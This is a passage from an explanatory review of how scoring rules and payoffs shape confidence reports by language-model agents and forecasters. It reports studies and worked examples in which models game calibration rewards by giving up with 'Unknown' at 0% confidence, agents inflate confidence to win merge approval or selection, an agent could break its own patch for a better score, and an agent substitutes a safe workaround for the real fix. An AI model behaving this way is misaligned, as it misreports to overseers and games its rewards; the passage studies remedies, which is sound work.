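|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, before HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
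| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correct minus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None, before mathematics | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, right-or-wrong reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, correct minus Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Adding the Brier term greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The model trained on HotpotQA with the right-or-wrong reward had a calibration error of 0.37. Its accuracy was 0.63, so it would have had the same error if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its confidence was no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones. That model had not been trained to state a confidence, and its reward did not depend on whether its stated confidence was accurate.

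The results are much weaker on kinds of question the models weren't trained on. The model trained on HotpotQA with the Brier reward had an average Brier score of 0.21 on other kinds of question, a little better than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. The version trained on mathematics scored 0.28, worse than always saying 50%. The Brier reward also helped a newer model, Qwen3-8B, less on HotpotQA, where its calibration error was 0.23 with the reward and 0.36 without it.

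*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) also avoided the danger of deliberately wrong answers, by keeping the model's answer to each trivia question fixed and training only how it stated its confidence. Because the model could not gain by changing its answer, the logarithmic score was safe to use. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical exam questions, which were not part of the training, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On common-sense questions it did not improve (0.28 before and 0.29 after).

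A reviewer that judges someone else's patch can't change the patch to improve its own score, so a developer can train it on calibration alone, provided its report doesn't affect the outcome. If the reviewer outputs its probability directly and the developer knows which patches passed, reinforcement learning isn't necessary. *Narrow Decision Models* explains that adjusting the parameters directly to improve a proper score has the same optimum and avoids the noise from sampling answers. An agent that both writes and rates the patch also needs a reward for getting the patch right.

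### When a wrong answer pays better

Damani and colleagues confirmed the danger in a simple game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then either predicted the next draw or gave an invalid answer. With the Brier reward, it predicted 34% of draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic reward, it soon gave the invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated but never right. Training on the Brier score alone, with no reward for correct answers, had the same effect on HotpotQA.

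On HotpotQA, though, the reward that combined correctness with a logarithmic penalty did little harm. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. Damani and colleagues concluded that models might often fail to exploit the flaw in practice. Tan and colleagues found that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, did exploit it on some sets of questions:

| Reward | HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, easy | The same, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
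|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 63% | 21% | 53% | 32% |
| Correct minus Brier | 63% | 20% | 51% | 31% |
| Correct minus twice Brier | 53% | 10% | 0% | 32% |
| Correct minus log penalty | 20% | 2% | 0% | 27% |

The figures are accuracies. In the collapsed runs, the model gave up, with answers such as "Unknown" at 0% confidence. On HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that the model will give up on hard BigMath problems, but it mostly kept trying. The average reward shows which behaviour would score highest, but training may not find that behaviour.

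Doubling the Brier penalty reduced accuracy on DeepMath to zero. A larger penalty raises the chance of success a model needs for an attempt to be worthwhile. With a Brier penalty multiplied by k, an honest attempt earns more on average than a surely wrong answer only if p, the probability of being correct, is above (k − 1)/k. That threshold is 50% at k = 2 and 75% at k = 4. Some developers may want a model to abstain below such a threshold, but Damani and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded early in training for abstaining may stop attempting hard questions and so never learn to solve them.

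When Tan and colleagues cut the logarithmic penalty to about a fifth of its size, the reward favoured a wrong answer only when the model's best answer had roughly a 1% chance or less of being right, and accuracy stayed normal. They also tested several other rewards that in theory never favour a wrong answer. These generally kept accuracy close to normal, but even a reward whose optimum is right can train a model poorly. With one that punishes overconfidence especially heavily, accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions was only 33%, compared with 53% for the right-or-wrong reward.

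### Self-knowledge or a way of stating numbers

A model that answers 62% of questions correctly could become calibrated by stating 62% confidence every time, like the base-rate reviewer with the hundred patches. One might therefore object that these rewards only teach a model to sound more modest.

The simplest version of this objection fails because training improved the ranking of answers by confidence, which lowering every number by the same amount would not have done. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' trivia test, the chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one rose from 59% to 86%. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test, it rose from 54% to 69%.

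The model may still have had the information all along. On the trivia questions, agreement among repeated samples ranked answers correctly 82% of the time without special training, and so did a small classifier that read the model's internal activity. On HotpotQA, token probabilities from a model trained only for correctness ranked its answers slightly better (72%) than the Brier-trained model's stated confidence did. Bani-Harouni and colleagues agree that training lets the model put into words information that its internal state already contained.

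Ni, Bi and colleagues build on the same idea in *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*. They first teach a model to state how consistent its own answers are, which requires no answer key, and then correct its stated confidence using 1,000 answers marked right or wrong. Using only these answers, about 0.18% of the marked answers available, worked almost as well as using all of them. So few would probably not be enough if the model had to learn from scratch what it knows.

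The objection is partly right, but it matters less than it seems. Training doesn't have to create new self-knowledge to help a maintainer if the model already has useful doubts that it fails to state. Some of what the model learns also carries over to new subjects, which a habit of saying 62% would not. On the medical questions, the trained model's ECE was 0.11, compared with 0.21 for the classifier.

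However, the transfer has clear limits. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in the distinct answers. On HotpotQA the total was close to 100%, as it should be, but on other kinds of question it was often higher.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, though writing out doubts before giving a number also helped. When the researchers told the Brier-trained HotpotQA model to skip that step, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. But asking the model trained only on right answers to write out its doubts reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea of reasoning about doubt by training on the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

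These results don't show that the trained number is honest, because the reward doesn't depend on what the model believes. Training could produce a model that is calibrated but dishonest, like the overconfident reviewer that shaded its reports. One could test for this with Smolin and Wilder's method, by checking whether the model's decisions and bets changed along with its stated confidence. A model that says 60% but still accepts bets that make sense only at 90% would have learned to state a better number without acting on it.

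## When the report also decides what happens

A proper score makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the score is all the reporter gets. Often the reporter also cares what someone will do in response to the report. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if rain is unlikely, and rent a banquet hall if the chance of rain is above some threshold. The town's weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she rents it. Whatever score the mayor uses to pay him, the kickback gives him a separate reason to report a chance of rain above the threshold.

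A coding agent can be in the same position. Suppose a maintainer lets the agent merge its own patch if it reports at least 70% confidence, and otherwise sends the patch to a human reviewer. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence-gated autonomy. If training has also rewarded the agent for finishing work without asking for help, the agent has an incentive to get approval apart from the score.

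### Why a threshold breaks honesty

Let b be the value of approval to the agent and w the weight of the Brier score in its payoff. An agent whose belief falls short of the threshold by d can report the threshold itself. This costs it w × d² in expected score and wins it b, so its net gain is

$$b - w\,d^2$$

and inflating pays whenever b is greater than w × d². With w = 1 and b = 0.04, it pays for every belief within 0.2 of the threshold. An agent that believes 65% loses 0.0025 points by reporting 70% and gains 0.04.

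Giving the score more weight narrows the range of beliefs at which the agent gains by inflating its report, but no finite weight eliminates that range. With w = 4, the agent inflates only when its belief is within 0.1 of the threshold.

Approval that rises smoothly with the report would do less damage. If every extra point of confidence added the same amount to the chance of approval, all agents with the same incentives would exaggerate by the same amount under the Brier score, except where reports were capped at 100%. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, point out that anyone reading the reports could then subtract that amount to recover the beliefs. With a threshold at 70%, agents that believe 55%, 60% and 69% all report 70%, so a reader can't tell them apart. But the smooth rule approves too many bad patches and too few good ones, so a maintainer who wants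 to approve only the good ones needs something like a threshold, which creates the incentive to lie.

### Language models competing for selection

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to this incentive. Six agents, running on two small Qwen3 models and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each proposed web content to answer a query. A coordinator passed on the proposals of the two agents that reported the highest confidence. The researchers fixed each agent's proposal, evidence and initial confidence, then asked the same model for a final confidence under different payoffs. The 200 queries gave 1,200 reports for each payoff.

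| Payoff described to the agent | Average change in confidence | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| None, just asked again | (baseline) | 0% |
| A reward for being selected | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same reward plus a Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The reports were noisy even without a reward. When the researchers asked again, the answers differed from the initial confidence by an average of 18.5 percentage points. But those changes can't explain a rise of 22 points above the baseline or the near-universal crossing.

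The Brier score prevented more inflation than its incentives would predict. In the settings Zhou and colleagues give, selection was worth one point and the Brier score had a weight of one. Since no misreport can lose more than one point of Brier score, an agent that could get itself selected would almost always gain by inflating, yet about half of the eligible agents didn't. When the researchers gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of each allowed report, 75.3% crossed the cutoff. The tool test also differed in other ways, but it suggests that some of the honesty in the first test came from models not working out which report had the highest expected payoff. A more capable model might work this out without the tool.

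### Cancelling the outside reward

Boutilier fixes this by having the mayor pay the forecaster a proper score, minus the value of the kickback whenever she rents the hall. He then gains nothing extra from the rental, so only the score matters and honest reporting is again his best choice. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting is a proper score minus the reporter's benefit from the decision.

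The mayor can promise to deduct whatever benefit the forecaster gets from her decision without telling him her threshold. She may also have to pay him a flat fee, because a forecaster who expects her to rent the hall anyway could do better by refusing to forecast and keeping his kickback. The fee doesn't depend on the report, so it doesn't change his incentive to be honest. Keeping the threshold secret without deducting anything helps less, because the forecaster can still guess the threshold and will shade his report if he is confident enough in his guess.

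The main difficulty is knowing how much the reporter benefits from each decision. If the mayor knows the forecaster's benefit from each decision only to within a range of width δ, he can gain at most δ by lying, provided she uses the same point in every range, such as the middle, as her estimate. Under the Brier score he will then misreport by at most √δ, so even a range 0.01 points wide allows a lie of ten percentage points. However, he gains by lying only when his true probability is near the mayor's threshold, where she is almost indifferent between park and hall, so a wrong decision does her little harm.

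Zhou and colleagues tested this compensation on their agents, along with a second repair that adds a pivot charge. Under the second, a selected agent receives credit if its proposal is relevant and is charged the value that the other agents would have contributed without it. This works much like an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a maintainer has time to merge one patch. One agent reports a 70% chance that its patch will pass, and a second agent believes its own has a 60% chance. If the second agent reports just over 70% and wins the slot, it expects 0.60 points of credit but incurs a pivot charge of 0.70, for a net loss of 0.10. It also loses 0.01 in Brier score, which is all it would lose under compensation alone. The pivot charge multiplies the loss by more when the second agent's belief is closer to the first agent's report. If they are one percentage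 point apart, exaggerating enough to win loses the second agent 0.0001 points under compensation alone and 0.0101 with the pivot charge, about a hundred times as much.

With the payoff tool, both repairs nearly eliminated the lying:

| | Brier score only | Compensation | Compensation and pivot charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between report and initial confidence | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
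| Agents that crossed the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries where the right two agents won, in the right order | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |

Here "right" means the order that the agents' initial confidence would have given. The simpler repair did better on that measure, apparently because the models more often picked the highest-paying report from the list.

Errors did less damage under the pivot charge. In further tests, a program chose the report that maximised each agent's payoff. When random errors of about 0.05 points were added to the payoffs, the wrong agents won, or won in the wrong order, in 18.6% of cases under compensation and 11.2% with the charge. When the researchers misjudged the value of selection by 5%, the share of queries with the right outcome fell from 100% to about 15% under compensation and to 46.5% with the charge. The threshold formula explains the drop under compensation.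 An uncompensated benefit of 0.05 points makes it worthwhile for an agent to cross the cutoff from as far as 22 percentage points below it. With the pivot charge and a single slot, that distance is only about 5 percentage points.

These results are weaker evidence about language models than they look, because a model that sees a list of payoffs only has to choose the largest number, and Zhou and colleagues did not test either repair without the tool. Their proof assumes that the coordinator knows exactly what selection is worth and can express it in the same units as the score. It also assumes that agents care only about the average payoff in the current round, don't collude, and can't change their proposals in response to the payments. A coordinator that settles only a random sample of reports can preserve the incentives on average, but the payments vary much more.

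If an agent's only benefit from being selected is points from the coordinator, the coordinator could stop awarding those points. Compensation matters when the benefit comes from the decision itself, as the forecaster's kickback does, but the size of the benefit is also hardest to know in those cases.

### Raising the bar

Compensation requires some way to charge the agent. Lovén and Tarkoma consider a maintainer who can't do this, because the agent has no money and its training already fixes the weight it gives to accuracy and approval. The maintainer can only choose which reports to approve. They show that the maintainer can let the agent exaggerate and set the approval threshold high enough to account for the exaggeration.

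Say that merging a good patch without human review gains the maintainer 3 points, merging a bad one costs 7, and sending the patch to a human gains nothing. Merging a patch with probability p of being good is then worth

$$3p - 7(1-p) = 10p - 7$$

points on average, which is positive when p is above 0.7. This is the maintainer's break-even probability. Suppose approval is worth 0.04 to the agent for each unit of weight it puts on the Brier score. The bar should be where an agent with a belief of exactly 0.7 is indifferent between honesty and inflation, which is the report r that satisfies

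$$(r - 0.7)^2 = 0.04$$

or r = 0.9. In general, the bar under the Brier score is the break-even probability plus the square root of the prize-to-score ratio.

| Belief | Report with a 70% bar | Result | Report with a 90% bar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | human review | 45% | human review |
| 60% | 70% | merged by mistake | 60% | human review |
| 69% | 70% | merged by mistake | 69% | human review |
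| 75% | 75% | merged | 90% | merged |
| 95% | 95% | merged | 95% | merged |

An agent that believes 69% would lose 0.0441 points by reporting 90%. That is more than approval is worth, so it reports 69% and its patch gets a human review. An agent that believes 75% would lose only 0.0225 points, so it reports 90% and gets approval. No agent reports anything between 70% and 90%, but every patch still ends up where it would have gone if the maintainer knew the agent's true belief.

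The chance of approval can rise in a straight line from zero at a report of 80% to certainty at 90%, and the same patches get through as with a sharp cutoff. A gentler slope starts to produce mistakes, because agents just above break-even report too low a confidence to guarantee approval.

To set the bar, the maintainer has to know its own break-even probability, the scoring rule, and the ratio of how much the agent values approval to how much it values accuracy. With the logarithmic score and the same ratio, the bar would be about 82% instead of 90%. The maintainer doesn't need to know how beliefs are distributed across patches. A moderate error in the ratio does limited harm. If the maintainer assumes 0.04 and the true value is 0.06, agents whose belief is 65.5% or higher get approval, and the patches merged by mistake are close to break-even.

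The method can fail when approval is worth too much to the agent. Under the Brier score, an agent that believes its patch has a 70% chance of being good expects to lose only 0.09 points by claiming certainty. If approval is worth more than that, the agent gains by overstating its confidence to clear any approval threshold. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the maintainer can still sort patches by approving claims of 100% only some of the time. If approval is worth 0.18 points, approving half of them restores the right cutoff, but half of the good patches then go to human review.

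The method also depends on the agent actually exaggerating. Suppose that the agent's beliefs are calibrated and spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The maintainer's average gain for each patch is then:

| | Bar at 70% | Bar at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Agent always reports honestly | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Agent inflates whenever it pays | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Raising the cutoff for an honest agent does as much damage as leaving it unchanged for a strategic one. The agents in Zhou and colleagues' first test included both kinds, since about half crossed the cutoff when a Brier score was at stake. Nobody seems to have measured the weight a deployed model gives approval relative to accuracy, and a maintainer would have to estimate this for each model before relying on a raised cutoff.

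Anyone else who uses the reports needs to know about the exaggeration. In the example, patches reported at exactly 90% have on average only an 80% chance of being good. That doesn't matter if the maintainer uses the number once and discards it, but it matters a lot if a release manager adds up the same numbers to estimate how many bugs the next version will contain. Lovén and Tarkoma conclude that such uses require correcting the report itself.

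### When only the chosen option gets a result

The reporters discussed so far had a stake in the decision. Even a reporter that cares only about its score can have a reason to lie if the decision determines which of its forecasts anyone can check.

A maintainer has two patches for the same bug and will merge the one that the reviewer reports is more likely to work. The reviewer's score is one minus the Brier score of its report on the merged patch. The reviewer believes that patch A has an 80% chance of working and patch B only 10%. If it reports both honestly, the maintainer merges A and the reviewer expects 0.84 points. If it reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the maintainer merges B and the reviewer expects 0.91 points, because it is 90% sure that B will fail. The lie about A doesn't lower its score, because A is never merged and nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

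Economists encountered this problem in decision markets, which Hanson proposed. Traders forecast the result of each possible decision, and the organiser uses the prices to decide. Othman and Sandholm gave the first formal treatment in 2010. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that if the organiser always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule is guaranteed to reward truthful reports.

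A different score fixes part of the problem. Suppose the maintainer gives the reviewer a point if the merged patch works, minus the Brier score. Damani and colleagues used this reward in training. If the merged patch has probability p of working, an honest reviewer expects a score of p², which is 0.64 for A and 0.01 for B. The reviewer therefore does best if the maintainer merges A and it reports A's chances truthfully. But it can report anything below 80% for B without lowering its score. This fits a result that Lovén and colleagues credit to Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), that when reports drive the decision, only the expected value of the recommended option can be elicited truthfully. That may be enough for a maintainer who just wants the better patch.

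To get honest numbers for both patches, the maintainer has to leave the choice partly to chance. It could merge the patch with the higher report 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, then divide the score by the chance that the merged patch had of being chosen. The reviewer's expected payment is

$$0.9 \times \frac{S_A}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{S_B}{0.1} = S_A + S_B$$

where S_A and S_B are the expected scores of its two reports. The probabilities cancel, so the reviewer can't gain by steering the decision, and lying about A now costs it 0.56 points. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved that some such randomness is unavoidable. As *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) states the theorem, a decision market is strictly proper if and only if every option has a non-zero chance of being chosen.

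One time in ten, the maintainer in the example merges a patch that has only a 10% chance of working, which lowers its overall success rate from 80% to 73%. It can reduce that loss by choosing the worse patch only 1% of the time, but then it has to multiply the score by a hundred each time. It also has to merge the worse patch as often as it promised. Once the reports are in, the maintainer knows which patch is better and has a reason to merge that one instead, and a reviewer that expects it to cheat will go back to lying.

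Two other approaches avoid deliberately bad choices. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking about an observable outcome that doesn't depend on the decision. The maintainer could ask how each patch will do on a set of hidden tests, then run the tests on both. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* has people report at the same time, without seeing one another's reports. None of them can be sure which decision will result, so to each reporter, every option already has some chance of being chosen.

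None of this removes rewards that come from outside the score. Randomising the decision works because the organiser controls the score and can correct it for the odds of each decision. A reviewer that wants patch B merged for its own reasons can still use its reports to change the chance of a merge.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In a decision market, each option has a fixed chance of success, and the report affects only which option the organiser picks. Some reports also change the chance of the event they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on it, and a warning that a patch is probably broken may prompt someone to fix it.

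Suppose a maintainer asks a reviewer how likely each feature is to be ready on time, then assigns more programmers to features with higher forecasts. The reviewer knows that a feature's chance of finishing on time is 10% after a forecast of 0%, and rises by 8 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the forecast.

| Forecast | Resulting chance of finishing on time | Expected Brier penalty |
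|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

A forecast of 50% is the only one that matches the probability it produces, but it has the worst expected score. The reviewer does best by claiming certainty one way or the other, because an extreme forecast makes the outcome more predictable. The score gives the reviewer no reason to prefer the claim that gets the feature finished over the one that gets it abandoned.

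Requiring self-consistent forecasts would not solve this, because there may be more than one. Suppose the feature would have a 5% chance of success if the reviewer forecast 5%, and a 70% chance if the reviewer forecast 70%. The reviewer could honestly give either forecast, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.05 for the first and 0.21 for the second. A reviewer paid by the Brier score would therefore choose 5%, and the feature would probably fail.

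The maintainer can remove the incentive by withholding a random share of forecasts until settlement and scoring only those. A forecast that nobody has read can't affect the outcome, and the reviewer doesn't know which forecasts will be scored. Alternatively, the maintainer can ask the reviewer for the chance of success with two programmers and with five, then choose between the two team sizes. This is a decision market again, and it needs the same randomness if the reviewer is to report both chances honestly.

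### Bets on one's own work

An agent that forecasts its own success has even more control over the outcome, because it does the work. Under the Brier score alone, an agent that has reported r gains

$$r^2 - (1-r)^2 = 2r - 1$$

points if its patch passes rather than fails. When r is below one half, this is negative. An agent that has reported 30% scores 0.4 points better if it then breaks its patch on purpose. An agent that plans ahead can do better still by reporting 0% and making sure it fails, as some of Damani and colleagues' models did with their invalid answers.

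Betting raises the same danger if the agent can bet on failure. Sports leagues don't let players bet against their own team for this reason. Suppose tickets that pay $1 if the patch passes trade at 50 cents, and the agent believes the patch has a 60% chance of passing. It expects to make 10 cents on each ticket it buys. If it sells tickets and sabotages the patch, it makes 50 cents on each, with no risk.

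Economists have studied scores that avoid this. Boutilier mentions work by Shi and colleagues on experts who can change the probabilities after giving their forecasts, and *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) reports that the literature calls scoring rules "principal-aligned" if they encourage only actions the organiser would want. Giving the agent one point for success, minus its Brier score, meets this condition for a single task, because passing earns it 2r points more than failing, and 2r is never negative. The random-price bet described earlier also meets it, because the agent only buys tickets on its own success.

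Neither gives the agent a steady reason to work hard, because the value of success depends on what the agent has reported. An agent that reported 90% gains 1.8 points by passing, while one that reported 10% gains only 0.2, so a pessimistic report can weaken the agent's incentive to succeed.

If the agent can choose its tasks, it also has a reason to avoid hard ones. With honest reports, that reward averages p², so a trivial fix with a 95% chance of success earns 0.90 points and a difficult bug with a 50% chance earns 0.25, even if the maintainer cares far more about the bug. The maintainer can instead scale the points for success by the task's value and leave the weight of the Brier score unchanged. Suppose a hard task is worth three times as much as an easy one, and the agent has a 40% chance of success on the hard task and 90% on the easy one. The hard task then earns 3 × 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.96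 points on average, and the easy one earns 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81. If the maintainer tripled the whole reward for the hard task, it would earn only 3 × 0.16 = 0.48, and the agent would still do better with the easy one.

Assigning the tasks doesn't fully remove the problem, because an agent can still choose how to do them. Lovén and colleagues describe "conservative refusal", in which an agent reports its confidence accurately and acts without asking, but replaces the best action with a safer one that it is sure will work. For example, an agent asked to find out why a program sometimes crashes might instead add a line that restarts it. The patch passes its tests, as the agent honestly predicted with 98% confidence, but the bug is still there. They prove that when some tasks are beyond what an agent can reliably do, it can't be as helpful, as calibrated and as independent as possible all at once.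 An agent that reports honestly and always picks the best action will therefore sometimes have to ask permission.

One solution they identify is to separate the roles, for example by asking one agent to write the patch and another to rate it. A reviewer that gains nothing from approval has no reason to inflate its report, and it can't sabotage a patch it doesn't control. But it may not know about shortcuts the first agent took, and it may be overconfident even without an incentive, as Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers were.

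## What competing for first place does to honest reports

A reviewer that doesn't care whether a patch gets merged may still want to outscore the other reviewers. Organisers often encourage this by offering a single prize for first place, because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer. When only rank counts, even a strictly proper score no longer makes honest reporting the best strategy.

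Suppose ten reviewers each report the chance that a patch will pass, and the best Brier score wins, with ties broken at random. Nine report 70%, and the tenth also believes the chance is 70%. If the tenth reports 70%, all ten tie and it has a 10% chance of winning. If it reports 71%, it beats everyone whenever the patch passes, so its chance of winning rises to 70%. The false report worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0001, but that doesn't matter to the reviewer if only first place counts. Even reporting 69% would triple its chance of winning, because it would then win whenever the patch fails.

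A report of 100% would do just as well as 71%, and the best choice depends on what the rivals report. If all ten reported 100%, each would win 10% of the time, and any one of them could raise their chance to 30% by dropping to 99%. Even a forecaster who reports the true probability may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes three forecasters who report 10%, 50% and 90% for an event whose true probability is 50%. The one who reports 50% can't win, because one of the other two is always closer to the outcome.

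In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) studied two forecasters who predict the same event and care about both their proper score and beating each other. They found that each forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0% or 100% than they believe. A well-calibrated forecaster who competes this way will therefore look overconfident. Someone who uses the forecasts can correct for the exaggeration only if they know how much each forecaster cares about winning.

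Changing the score doesn't help, because *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* proves that no contest makes honesty strictly best unless it picks the winner partly at random. A contest has only a few possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some misreports must do as well as the honest one. The paper also describes how Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the competition site Kaggle to predict college basketball games. He explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which won prizes.

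### Long contests

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that when one forecaster is far better than the rest, having enough questions for luck to even out does not restore honest reporting, as many organisers expect it to.

Suppose one reviewer knows that each of twelve patches has a 90% chance of passing, while its rivals know nothing and report 50% every time. If the reviewer reports 90%, it wins as long as fewer than 30% of the patches fail. Reporting 70% worsens its expected Brier score, but it then wins as long as fewer than 40% fail, which cuts its chance of losing from 2.6% to 0.4%. Monroe and colleagues prove that the effect persists in longer contests. With 32 or more such questions, reporting 70% throughout beats any set of reports that stays within about four percentage points of what the reviewer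 believes, provided the rivals report roughly what they believe.

But the gain from hedging shrinks as the contest gets longer. Over a hundred patches, an honest reviewer in this position would lose fewer than one contest in a million. Honesty also gains it almost nothing, so a clear leader's reports can differ greatly from its beliefs without affecting its rank. A weak forecaster has a motive to exaggerate, because it needs a lucky streak to win and exaggerating makes its score more variable. Monroe and colleagues find that two contestants will be roughly honest if both think they can win and neither knows much about the other's reports. These conditions are more likely in a contest of moderate length, before the better forecaster has built a large lead.

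Simulations suggest that the distortions can be large in short contests. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated 35 forecasters, in four groups, answering ten yes-or-no questions. Skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100% were the most likely to reach the top five. Honest forecasters of the same skill did worst, behind even the unskilled. In a simulated contest with 100 forecasters and 30 questions about quantities, a forecaster who knew the odds perfectly reached the top five about 10% of the time, compared with about 15% for forecasters whose predictions were slightly off-centre.

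### Picking the winner by lottery

The remedy that Witkowski and colleagues propose in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* is to award one point per question by lottery. With n forecasters, forecaster i gets the point with probability

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s_j\right)$$

where s is a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls with the gap between their own score and the others' average. The forecaster with the most points at the end wins. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004) had already used the same comparison to set payments, and self-financed wagering works in a similar way.

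A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so it can raise its chance of a point only by raising its own expected score, which an honest report does. An extra point can only help it finish first, so honesty is best on every question, whoever is ahead. The proof assumes that forecasters see the questions as independent. The organiser also has to wait until all the reports are in before drawing any winners.

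In the contest with ten reviewers, reporting 71% instead of 70% now lowers the tenth reviewer's chance of winning from 10% to 9.999%. The lottery removes the reason to lie, but it gives a good forecaster only a small advantage. With n forecasters, none can have more than a 2/n chance of winning a point. In a field of 100, a forecaster who is always right while the other 99 are always wrong gets only 2% of the points on average.

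The best forecaster therefore needs a very long contest to stand out. Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of questions the lottery needs to find a near-best forecaster reliably grows in proportion to n log n. If everyone were honest, simply picking the highest total score would need a number proportional to log n. They propose a compromise, which is to draw a single winner at the end, with each forecaster's chance proportional to

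$$e^{\eta \times \text{total score}}$$

The organiser chooses η. Under this rule, a forecaster's best report is never more than 4η from its belief, so setting η = 0.025 limits the distortion to ten percentage points.

To compare the three methods, suppose one forecaster out of 100 scores 0.1 better per question on average than the other 99, who are all equally good. After 1,000 questions under the lottery, the best forecaster can expect about 11 points and each of the others about 10, but the luckiest of the 99 will typically have 18 or 19.

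| How the organiser picks the winner | Honesty | Best forecaster wins after 1,000 questions | After 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | not guaranteed | almost certainly, if all are honest | almost certainly, if all are honest |
| One lottery point per question | exact | about 2% of the time | about 5% of the time |
| Single draw with η = 0.025 | within ten points | about 11% of the time | almost certainly |

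A long contest identifies the best forecaster far more accurately if its rules allow slightly dishonest reports. With few questions, neither lottery is good at finding the best forecaster in a large field. The Kaggle contest that Landgraf won had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 questions.

An organiser could also split the prize according to score instead of choosing one winner. Sempere and Lawsen warn that if the shares are nearly equal, forecasters have little reason to do more than enter the crowd's median. Metaculus' *New Tournament Scoring* discusses making each share proportional to the square or the exponential of a forecaster's total score, so that the best forecasters would get more. With the exponential, one person ends up with all the money over many questions. The square restores some of the incentive to gamble, because the expected square of a total score is the square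 of its expected value plus its variance.

### Choosing which questions to answer

A leaderboard that ranks forecasters by their average score gives them a reason to skip uncertain questions, which are often the ones where people most need a forecast. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly, because an honest forecast would have an expected score worse than 0.09. Any report between 30% and 70% is certain to worsen their average.

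The organiser can require everyone to answer everything. This suits AI systems, which can easily answer hundreds of questions, but people with less time may drop out or guess. A milder rule fills each gap with the crowd's forecast. An earlier Metaculus tournament did this by giving forecasters the same score as the median for the days before their first entry. Sempere and Lawsen point out that such a rule doesn't reward people for answering first.

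Metaculus's peer score compares forecasters only with others who answered the same question. This adjusts for the question's difficulty but doesn't make every question equally attractive. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows that it won't happen, reporting 0% improves on the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. A forecaster who usually beats the crowd by more than that will lower their average margin by answering.

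Adding up scores instead of averaging them removes this problem, because forecasters raise their expected total by answering any question on which they expect to beat the others. Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores to keep them from reaching the top by getting lucky on a few questions, and to encourage them to answer more, which makes the estimates of their skill more precise. In its spring 2026 tournament, two bots had averages high enough for the top five but finished 21st and 41st after answering only 137 and 51 of the 297 scored questions. To match the winner's total, the bot with 51 answers would have needed to average about 107 points per question, compared with the winner's 19.

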